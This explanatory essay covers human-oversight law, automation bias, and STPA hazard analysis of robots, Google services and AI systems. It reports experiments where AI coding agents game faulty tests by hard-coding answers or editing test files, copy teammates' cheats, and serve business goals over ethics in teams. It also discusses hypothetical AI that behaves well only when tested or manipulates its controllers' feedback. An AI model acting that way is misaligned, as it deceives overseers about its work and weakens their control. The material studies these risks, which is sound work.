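None of this applies yet. The rules were due to cover many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments published in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties that the proposal for these amendments would delay. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Under the original Act, the second group included many medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

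Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Explaining automation bias to Skitka's participants did not help them notice what the machine missed. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A provider might try to satisfy this with a warning in the manual and a stop button, but a regulator could take it to mean that the provider must show how many errors the people overseeing the system catch.

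Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems by suggesting that somebody will catch the errors, while blame shifts from the agencies and developers to the person overseeing the system. This shift of blame resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish described, except that here a law would help to create it.

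One answer is that imperfect checkers are still worth having. Chanda's dermatologists resisted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that could have misled them, and a patient is better off when the doctor resists a wrong answer. But these dermatologists had expertise and had already answered the question themselves. A user asked to approve the sixtieth command of the afternoon may have neither advantage, and Green's argument is much stronger for such users.

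Other defenders point out that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several, including having somebody who can answer for the decision and treating the people it affects with dignity. These are good reasons to have a person hear an appeal against a refused loan, but they don't support a claim that the person makes the system more accurate. A law with several purposes should make clear which one it is relying on.

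Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before the public reviews the decision. He did not propose removing people. Anthropic's experiment was roughly the kind of test his proposal would require. Human approval did badly, and the company stopped relying on it by default. But Anthropic chose the test, ran it on its own product and decided how to respond, whereas Green wanted the public to have a say.

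## AI agents that behave well alone and cheat in groups

In most of the cases so far, the component that behaved differently around others was a person. It can also be an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Agents now often work in teams and build on one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether they learn to cheat this way. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

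The agents ran on six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results below are for that model unless another is named. Vaid has a stake in a start-up that simulates groups of agents.

### A test that no correct program can pass

Each agent had to write a short program, and a set of tests compared the program's output with expected answers. One expected answer was wrong, so every correct program failed that test. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) uses similar tasks. In one, the program has to recognise leap years, and the faulty test counts 1900 as one. An agent can pass by adding a line that gives the wrong answer for 1900 only.

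Vaid counted this, and any change to the test file, as cheating. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The instructions forbade it and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could stop and explain, or submit a correct program that failed one test.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because one test was faulty, the check accepted the cheats and rejected the correct programs.

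### What the agents did

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

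Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The teams had produced these cheats themselves, so the agents that saw one may have had problems that were more tempting to cheat on. But planting cheats also raised the rate, from 44 per cent of agents with no accepted cheat in the record to 96 per cent with one. The sentence about acceptance therefore probably explains a good part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent, and the example explains the rest.

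Other models gave different results. When one accepted cheat was in view, the rate of cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where an accepted cheat was in view.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic check had labelled it rejected. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the teammate, cheating fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code stayed where other agents could read it, and Vaid did not test the obvious remedy of removing it.

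Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82 per cent if the record showed it as accepted.

The habit lasted within a conversation. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen cheating accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39 per cent against 32 per cent.

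### How a low rate becomes a high one

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. In every network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 agents always submitted correct code, and the other 191 were free to do either. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

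About 21 of the 191 agents (11 per cent) cheated in the first round after the planted cheater did. At most six agents in a network had it as a neighbour, so roughly 15 must have started cheating without an example. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty, which suggests that seeing honest attempts fail can lead agents to cheat. On a second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

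A made-up example shows how a group can turn a low rate into a high one. Suppose that an agent cheats 2 per cent of the time when it sees no cheat and 40 per cent of the time when it sees at least one. Each round, it sees the work of six others picked at random. If a share *x* of the agents cheat in one round, the share in the next round is:

0.02(1 − *x*)⁶ + 0.40[1 − (1 − *x*)⁶]

The share of agents that cheat rises from 2 per cent to 6, 14, 25 and 33 per cent over the next four rounds, then levels off near 38. If agents cheated only 10 per cent of the time after seeing another agent cheat, the share would level off below 4 per cent. A tester who ran each kind of agent alone would measure 2 per cent for both and could not tell them apart.

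The outcomes differ because cheats multiply only in the first case. Each cheat reaches six agents on average, so while cheats are rare, each one adds about 6 × 0.38 = 2.3 new ones in the first case and about 6 × 0.08 = 0.5 in the second.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a similar threshold for chains of agents in which each works from *k* programs that passed the tests. A rare cheat becomes more common if *R* is greater than 1, where:

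*R* = *k*θ/*u*

Here θ is the chance that an agent adopts the cheat when exactly one of the *k* programs contains it, and *u* is the chance that it writes a passing program when none does. Good programs displace cheats, so a more capable agent spreads them less. With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, *R* is about 0.6 for an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and 1.7 for one that succeeds 30 per cent. The same willingness to cheat could therefore be harmless on easy work but let cheats spread on hard work.

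### What a test of one agent leaves out

Vaid's agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating whether they worked alone or in teams. The 7 per cent figure was accurate only for an agent with no record to read.

A tester can find the problem with a single agent and a planted record, as Vaid did in many experiments. But it is hard to know what to plant, because a group's record is produced by the agents' interaction. Hu and colleagues found that as one cheat passed along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. A tester who planted the original cheat would have missed the more persuasive versions.

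Testing a small group may not be enough either. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of language models that had to agree on one of two words. A single Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more.

A group's history can also matter. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had 50 copies of a model repeatedly choose between two opinions after seeing the others' choices. On one question, adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion switched the group to the opinion it normally rejected, and the group kept that opinion after those agents were removed. On another question, the group returned to its usual opinion even after the researchers had added and removed 225 such agents.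 The experiment measured stated opinions, not actions, so it is only loosely comparable with cheating.

### A smaller effect, and a different ranking of models

Ozer and colleagues found a much weaker influence. They put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three and added a scripted teammate. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated, about the same as when agents worked alone. When it said that it had cheated and that everyone did, 66.2 per cent cheated. When it said it had left the faulty test failing and reported the problem, 55.7 per cent cheated.

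One reason is that there was less room for cheating to rise. The instructions told every agent that the task counted as accepted when all tests passed, and that it had already failed three times. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, usually before the teammate spoke, and never read the message. The two Claude models never cheated. DeepSeek's agents usually tried an honest solution first and were easier to influence. They cheated 78 per cent of the time with a silent teammate, 98 per cent with a cheating one and 45 per cent with an honest one. Another reason is that Ozer's agents only read a remark in a chat, whereas most of Vaid's could see code that worked.

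Claude models do not always resist copying other models' cheating. Hu and colleagues trained small models until they cheated regularly, then showed their code to other models. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 adopted one cheat in 85 per cent of its programs and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent. This is roughly the reverse of Vaid's ranking, but the model versions and the cheat were different. Hu's cheat was a settings file that reported failed tests as passed and looked like an ordinary part of the testing setup. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it adopted the cheat in up to 25 per cent of cases.

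An agent that does not copy a cheat may still leave it in place. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on the project 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they learned from it.

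### Whether the agents failed

Vaid's cheating agents failed by Leveson's definition, because their instructions forbade what they did. The faulty test had also failed, in the same sense as the false oil signal at the chemical plant, so this was not an accident in which no part failed.

It still had much in common with one. The automatic check worked as specified, and its labels made the agents far more likely to fail. A spare agent would not have helped much, because it would have read the same record. Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices even without imitating one another. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Backup agents are therefore especially likely to fail together.

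Other groups of agents come closer to Leveson's category. Anthropic asked several agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic mentions no rule against frequent requests, and one agent doing this would probably have caused little trouble. As with the reactor's valves, the remedy is to change how the parts interact, for example by limiting how often each agent may send requests.

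In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 business tasks that raised an ethical problem, both as a single agent and as a team of agents with different roles. The teams served the business goals better but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters scored the ethics of the teams' consulting proposals at 0.38 and the single agent's at 0.72.

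A single agent saw the whole problem. In a team, a manager divided it up, and an agent that was asked only for a financial projection supplied one without considering whom the plan might hurt. That agent completed its assignment but didn't behave the way its training was meant to ensure. Some agents did object, and the other agents on their team stopped emailing them.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a medical task, but not on a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in the GPT models they tested. So training single agents better can make a team safer, but it doesn't do so reliably.

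### The agent and the operator

Hendrycks's diligent operator and Vaid's agent both behave differently when they don't work alone. The operator does less because the machine seems to be handling the task. The agent keeps working, but the record changes what it treats as allowed. The sentence about acceptance was enough to make many single agents cheat, and agents that copied a cheat often cited its acceptance in their written reasoning.

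Permission cannot fully explain the cheating, since agents also copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record. They learned from the code how to pass a test that honest work could not pass. The new radar crew over Iraq, whose instructor told them to ignore the helicopters, may be a closer human parallel than the operator.

One agent's cheating can also lead the next agent to cheat, because the cheat goes into the record that the next agent reads. An operator who stops watching a gauge, by contrast, does not usually make the next operator do the same. Vaid therefore suggests changing the agents' record so that code is labelled as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

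Some AI agents neglect checks in a way closer to the operator's. Shen's reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a colleague's code without looking for conflicts with their own code. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) let agents give up part of their own score to discover a danger facing another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol checked 99 per cent of the time when checking lowered its score by 0.15 points, but 4 per cent of the time when it lowered its score by 0.40. It had no reason to think someone else was checking. It behaved more like Moray and Inagaki's ideal monitor, who checks only when the benefit outweighs the sacrifice, except that another agent bore most of the risk.

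### When a group does better

Working in groups can also make AI systems safer, as the honest teammate did in Ozer's experiment. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), weak AI monitors judged whether a stronger agent had sabotaged its work. Groups of three that discussed a case reached more accurate verdicts than the average of their members' separate ratings.

Discussion helped less when each agent held only part of the evidence. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong choice. With most of its models, the groups chose correctly 17 to 36 per cent of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Only groups of its Mythos 5 model came close, at about 85 per cent. A developer who adds agents to check one another's work should therefore make sure each one can see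 all the evidence and records its judgement before seeing the others'.

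## STPA: looking for unsafe interactions before the accident

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), lets developers look for unsafe interactions in a system before anyone builds it. Analysts start from the harm they want to avoid and work out which commands could cause it, whether or not any part breaks.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, applied STPA to MammoBot, a research prototype of a robot that helps women have breast X-rays. The patient has to hold a strenuous position for each picture, and some women with little upper-body strength cannot do it. Radiation prevents staff from holding them in place, so the robot's two arms do. Heat-sensing cameras follow the patient's posture, force sensors in the robot's wrists measure how hard it pushes, and a radiographer supervises. Many of the hazards the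 team found involved no component failure and arose because, for example, someone acted too early or misread what the machine was doing.

### The four steps

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) divides STPA into four steps. Stefanakos and colleagues describe three. They don't formally list losses or draw a control structure, but their description of the robot includes the information needed to do both.

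First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For MammoBot, the losses include an injury, a dose of radiation that produces no usable picture, and a cancer that doctors miss because the picture is poor. The hazards include an X-ray beam that is on while the patient is moving and a patient without the support she needs. Each hazard leads to a safety constraint for the designers, such as "no X-ray unless the patient and the arms are still".

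The second step is to draw the control structure. The radiographer controls the X-ray machine, gives the robot its orders, and approves each planned movement before the arms carry it out. The robot's software controls the arms. The cameras and force sensors send information back to the software, and the radiographer gets information from a screen and from the patient. The robot moves the patient, but she is also a controller, because she can stop it by saying "stop".

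In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. The table applies the four possibilities to one command from a person and one from software. At the end of a session, the software softens the arms so that they yield when the patient moves.

| How the command is unsafe | Radiographer triggers the X-ray | Software softens the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when necessary | No picture, and a longer session | The patient stays in a tiring position |
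| Given when it should not be | Radiation for no purpose | The patient loses support that she is leaning on |
| Wrong time | Too early, and the picture blurs, so she needs a second dose | Too early, and she shifts before the arms have stopped |
| Wrong length of time | Too long, and the dose is excessive | Too short, and the arms stiffen before she is clear of them |

Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA only for what people do, and a related method called SHARD for the software. Most of the right-hand column comes from SHARD. SHARD has no category for duration, so the last row extends their results.

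The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give the unsafe command. A radiographer might trigger the X-ray too early because the clinic is busy, because a status light is easy to misread, or because the patient has moved since the system accepted her posture. The software might soften the arms too early because it has miscounted the pictures and registered the session as finished. In both cases the controller's process model is wrong.

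The team turned these findings into requirements. One keeps the X-ray locked until four things are true at once: the patient's posture is steady, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. Another makes the system wait a minimum time after any change of posture. A third makes the screen show when an automatic judgement is provisional. The lock works whether the radiographer was hurried, misled or distracted, so its designers did not need to foresee every reason someone might press the button early.

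Altogether the STPA found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, and the team rated 19 of them as high hazards.

### A safety requirement that may be unsafe

The finished requirements may themselves create an unsafe interaction. One requires the robot to soften its arms when it detects that the patient is uncomfortable. Another requires it to adopt a low-force, low-rigidity posture after any interruption, before staff step in. Both are sensible because the robot should not grip a person in pain.

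But the patient needs the robot because she cannot hold herself up for long. In its own analysis, the team rates removing the robot's support while she still relies on it as a high hazard, and recommends softening the arms only when she is stable and all movement has finished. If she complains of pain halfway through a movement, the first rule requires the arms to soften at once, which goes against the recommendation. A programmer who followed the first rule exactly could leave her slumping in her wheelchair even though every part of the robot worked as specified.

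This may not happen in practice. Soft arms can still carry some weight, and the team also asks for safe limits on how soft they may become. But the requirements don't specify which rule takes priority. Analysts need to repeat the four steps after changing the design, because each new constraint can interact with the rest of the design.

### Why a search for failures would miss this

Engineers who applied failure modes and effects analysis to MammoBot would list part failures such as a dead camera, a force sensor that reads too low and an X-ray button that sticks. They would have no reason to list a working button that a competent radiographer presses one second too soon, or arms that soften exactly when required. Engineers on the Mars lander gained confidence in the software by testing the case of a sensor stuck in the "on" position, but the danger came from a sensor that was working.

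Fault trees are harder to dismiss because they start from a loss, as STPA does, and an analyst can put any event in them, including a radiographer's hasty action. JPL's experts put the lander's premature signal in theirs. But engineers usually continue down the tree until they reach failures whose probabilities they can estimate and combine, and software that follows a bad instruction has no failure rate. So a fault tree contains an unsafe interaction only if somebody has already thought of it, and nothing in the procedure prompts analysts to look for one.

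The idea of looking beyond failures also predates STPA. In the 1960s, chemical engineers developed the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" and asks what each deviation would do. SHARD adapts this to computers with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. The first four closely match STPA's questions about commands. STPA differs more in its second and fourth steps, where analysts treat people and organisations as controllers and ask what each one believes about the process.

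### Evidence that the method works

Stefanakos and colleagues used both SHARD and STPA on the same robot, and believe that either method alone would probably have missed hazards. They ended with 27 requirements, 19 revised and eight new. They attributed 13 of these changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone, and seven to the two together.

The team deliberately gave technical faults to one method and human actions to the other, so the results don't show that SHARD is the better method. Even so, both methods identified the early X-ray, and SHARD also picked up staff who hurriedly mark a patient as ready when she is not. STPA's clearest addition was the patient's own actions. She may flinch when an arm moves, misunderstand an instruction or keep quiet about pain. STPA also identified radiographers who trust the automation too much. A proper comparison would need separate teams to analyse the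 whole robot, each with one method, and someone else to judge which of the hazards they found were real.

Barrett and colleagues go further and say that STPA has "been proven" able to find hazards that other common methods missed, citing Leveson's own book. They also cite a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI system and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. That is weak evidence for STPA in particular, because almost any checklist might improve on an unstructured search.

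*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a 2009 article by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, reports several uses of STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. In one, they built a mathematical model of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In the model, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone, and made the design much less safe. Managers found this surprising and persuasive, but the result comes from a model that the method's advocates built, and it does not show that any accident rate fell.

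Google has adopted STPA on a larger scale. It first used the method in 2020, according to slides published by the computing association USENIX (2025). Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain why in their USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google*. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running. Google's engineers had concentrated for some 15 years on making systems behave as designed, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss now also ask, "is 'the way we designed it' correct?"

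A 2021 incident at Google, as besthub.dev summarises it, shows the kind of problem STPA looks for. Google gave each internal service a quota of computing resources, and a program reduced the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. Reducing a quota is a control action, and it becomes unsafe if it leaves the service with less than it needs, even though the program is following its rule. A service can stay in that state for a long time before anything goes wrong, which gives engineers a chance to notice and correct it.

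Google says it has had increasing success in finding problems before they cause outages, but it is judging its own programme, and its staff help teach the method. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), the slides for a workshop, lists two Google employees alongside John Thomas of MIT, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Other methods had already made failures at Google rarer as its services grew, so a further fall would not by itself show that STPA had worked. Google is also adapting the method to make it more practical, according to its podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, so its results may not apply to STPA as Leveson wrote it.

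None of this evidence includes a controlled trial or a measured fall in accidents. For rare disasters, nobody could run such a trial in a reasonable time. Calculated figures are a poor substitute. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, although Leveson and colleagues note that the calculated mean time between failures for nuclear plants of its design is 10,000 years.

Google, however, could run a trial, because online services go down fairly often. Suppose each service has one major outage a year on average and STPA would halve them. If Google chose about 50 services at random for STPA and left 50 similar ones without it, the difference would probably be clear within a year. This would be much better evidence than anyone has now, though it would not prove that STPA prevents plane crashes.

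### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow would expect even a careful analysis to fall short. He holds that some accidents are bound to happen in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling, and that safeguards add complexity, which creates new ways for things to go wrong. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Its core partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, which engineers had installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and stopped the flow of coolant. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a complex, tightly coupled system if its worst accident would be extremely serious.

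Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high reliability organisations and attributed their good records to expertise, the priority given to safety, attention to small problems, backup people and equipment, and the freedom of front-line staff to act. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

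Leveson and colleagues reject both conclusions. They first argue that Perrow's categories don't match the accident record. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing and mining in safer categories, but many refineries, chemical plants and mines have had high accident rates.

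This evidence against Perrow is weaker than it looks. If the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation were 2 per cent a year, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of going 60 years without one. The mines do not count against him either, because his theory is about system accidents, and a mine can be dangerous for simpler reasons. The record of airliners is better evidence because they make so many flights.

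Their criticism of Perrow's categories is stronger. He placed whole industries in them, although two plants that make the same product can have very different designs. He also admitted that he may have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues offer spacecraft as a counterexample, saying that spacecraft designers prefer loose coupling. This is hard to reconcile with the Mars lander, where a jolt in one leg was enough to stop the engines.

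Their best argument is that safeguards need not add complexity. Perrow's case depends on redundancy, which does add it, but engineers have other options. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate two processes so that trouble in one cannot reach the other, or use connectors that fit only the right way round. Some of these make the system simpler. The missing line of code would have saved the Mars lander by removing an unsafe interaction, without adding a device.

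Dulac and colleagues add that engineers can limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every cause. A ship needs lifeboats whatever makes it sink. Similarly, MammoBot's X-ray lock protects against many causes of early exposure. This partly answers Perrow, whose system accidents are by definition those nobody foresaw, but the lock itself depends on sensors and software that could interact badly with something else.

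Part of the dispute is about the word "inevitable". If an accident has a fixed chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of at least one accident approaches certainty as the number of years *n* grows, however small the yearly chance *p* is. In that sense Perrow is right, but the same is true of simple systems. The size of *p* matters much more. If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance of an accident within 50 years is about 39 per cent; if *p* is 1 in 10,000, it is about half of one per cent. Leveson and colleagues show convincingly that good design can lower *p* without adding an equal risk elsewhere, but not that it can always lower *p* far enough. Designers often accept complexity because it makes a system more efficient, and may refuse to give it up. Perrow's advice still makes sense for a system that nobody will simplify and whose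 worst accident would be intolerable.

Leveson and colleagues rightly criticise the high reliability researchers for choosing organisations with good records and then crediting whatever practices they found there. The researchers did not look at organisations with bad records, so they could not know whether those had the same practices. The chosen cases were also unusually favourable. By the researchers' own account, people in these organisations understood almost all the technical aspects of their work. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could easily cancel flights in bad weather. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and generous distances between aircraft.

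SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that keeps submarines from flooding, is the only organisation that Leveson and colleagues found to have successfully put safety above everything else. They report that no submarine was lost to hull failure in 45 years. But the programme covers little besides flooding, and a flooded submarine is no use for any mission, so safety rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), however, counts one loss among the submarines the programme covered, the USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

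The sailor can safely have the power to call off a carrier landing because the aircraft then flies off into nearly empty sky. At a busy airport, Leveson and colleagues point out, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Designers can safely give anyone the power to stop something if stopping leads to a safe state. MammoBot's patient can stop the robot at any time, as she should be able to, but her safety depends on what the arms do next.

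### Control loops that contain AI

Barrett and colleagues use STPA to organise worries about people losing control of AI. They take the simplest possible loop, in which a person controls a process that contains an AI system, and ask how each part could contribute to a loss. The results form a table of prompts that someone responsible for a particular AI system can use in the fourth step of an STPA.

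Many of the entries describe a wrong process model. The person in control may believe that the AI pursues one goal when its training rewarded a slightly different one, and the tests may not have distinguished the two. The AI may have behaved well during testing because it recognised the test. The person may also overestimate the AI's abilities and rely on it for work it can't do. In other entries the person understands the situation but may depend on the AI too much to switch it off when they know they should, or act too slowly to keep up with it. A government may mistake a few years of luck for safety and relax its rules, much as the task force over Iraq let its safeguards lapse.

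Unlike most things engineers control, an AI system may affect its own feedback. A reactor's temperature, for example, is the same whether or not anyone is watching the gauge. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that manipulates the information its controller receives, or that gets around an order by claiming that the person giving it is an impostor. Analysts normally ask whether feedback could be missing, late or wrong. With an AI, they also have to ask whether the system could change it. If it could, the controller needs a source of information the AI cannot reach.

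The prompts are plausible, but there is little evidence that they work. The team tried them on one invented case, an AI agent that reads chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to apply, but they had written it themselves. They did not compare it with any other method, and they acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything. Google is less cautious, and its slides describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

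The simple loop also leaves out groups of interacting agents, so it would not cover how Vaid's agents picked up cheating from one another. Nor does it include AI in the controller's position, where Uber's software was. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach suits far more capable AI. They suggest that if no control structure could work for such a system, an analysis might at least show its designers that they should not build it, which would be Perrow's conclusion reached by different reasoning.

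Kroll and colleagues are more interested in AI systems already in use. The AUC in their title, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model distinguishes one kind of case from another. They argue that a good score does not make a system safe, because the score measures one component and safety depends on the whole. They think most work on AI safety makes the same mistake by concentrating on better models, filters and benchmarks. They recommend STAMP as a promising alternative, and side with Leveson against Perrow on added safeguards, provided that engineers derive each one from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model.

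They also ask whether the method suits systems that people specify "inductively rather than procedurally". Engineers normally write down what a component should do, but much of a trained model's specification consists of examples, and nobody has stated the right output for most of the inputs it will receive. By Leveson's definition, a harmful output for one of those inputs would not count as a failure.

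Kroll gives the example of a US health care model that helped decide which high-risk patients should get care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

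An analyst can do the first three steps of STPA without knowing how this model works inside. The hazard is that a seriously ill patient goes without care, and the unsafe control action is a decision not to offer it. In the fourth step, the analyst would ask how the model could rate an ill patient as healthy. Since the model measures illness only by cost, the obvious question is which ill patients have low costs. STPA could therefore have led someone to this problem, but they would still have had to test the model on data to find out which patients it would get wrong.

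Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake a pass for proof of safety. An analysis covers only what the analysts include in it, and years without an accident do not show that there are no hazards. They also doubt that any test helps much if managers release products that fail it. Safety reviewers need the authority to delay a release, and the organisation has to agree to this before a deadline makes a delay harder to accept. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a model of the clinic and the judgement of experts, and they treat their requirements only as a starting point for testing the robot.
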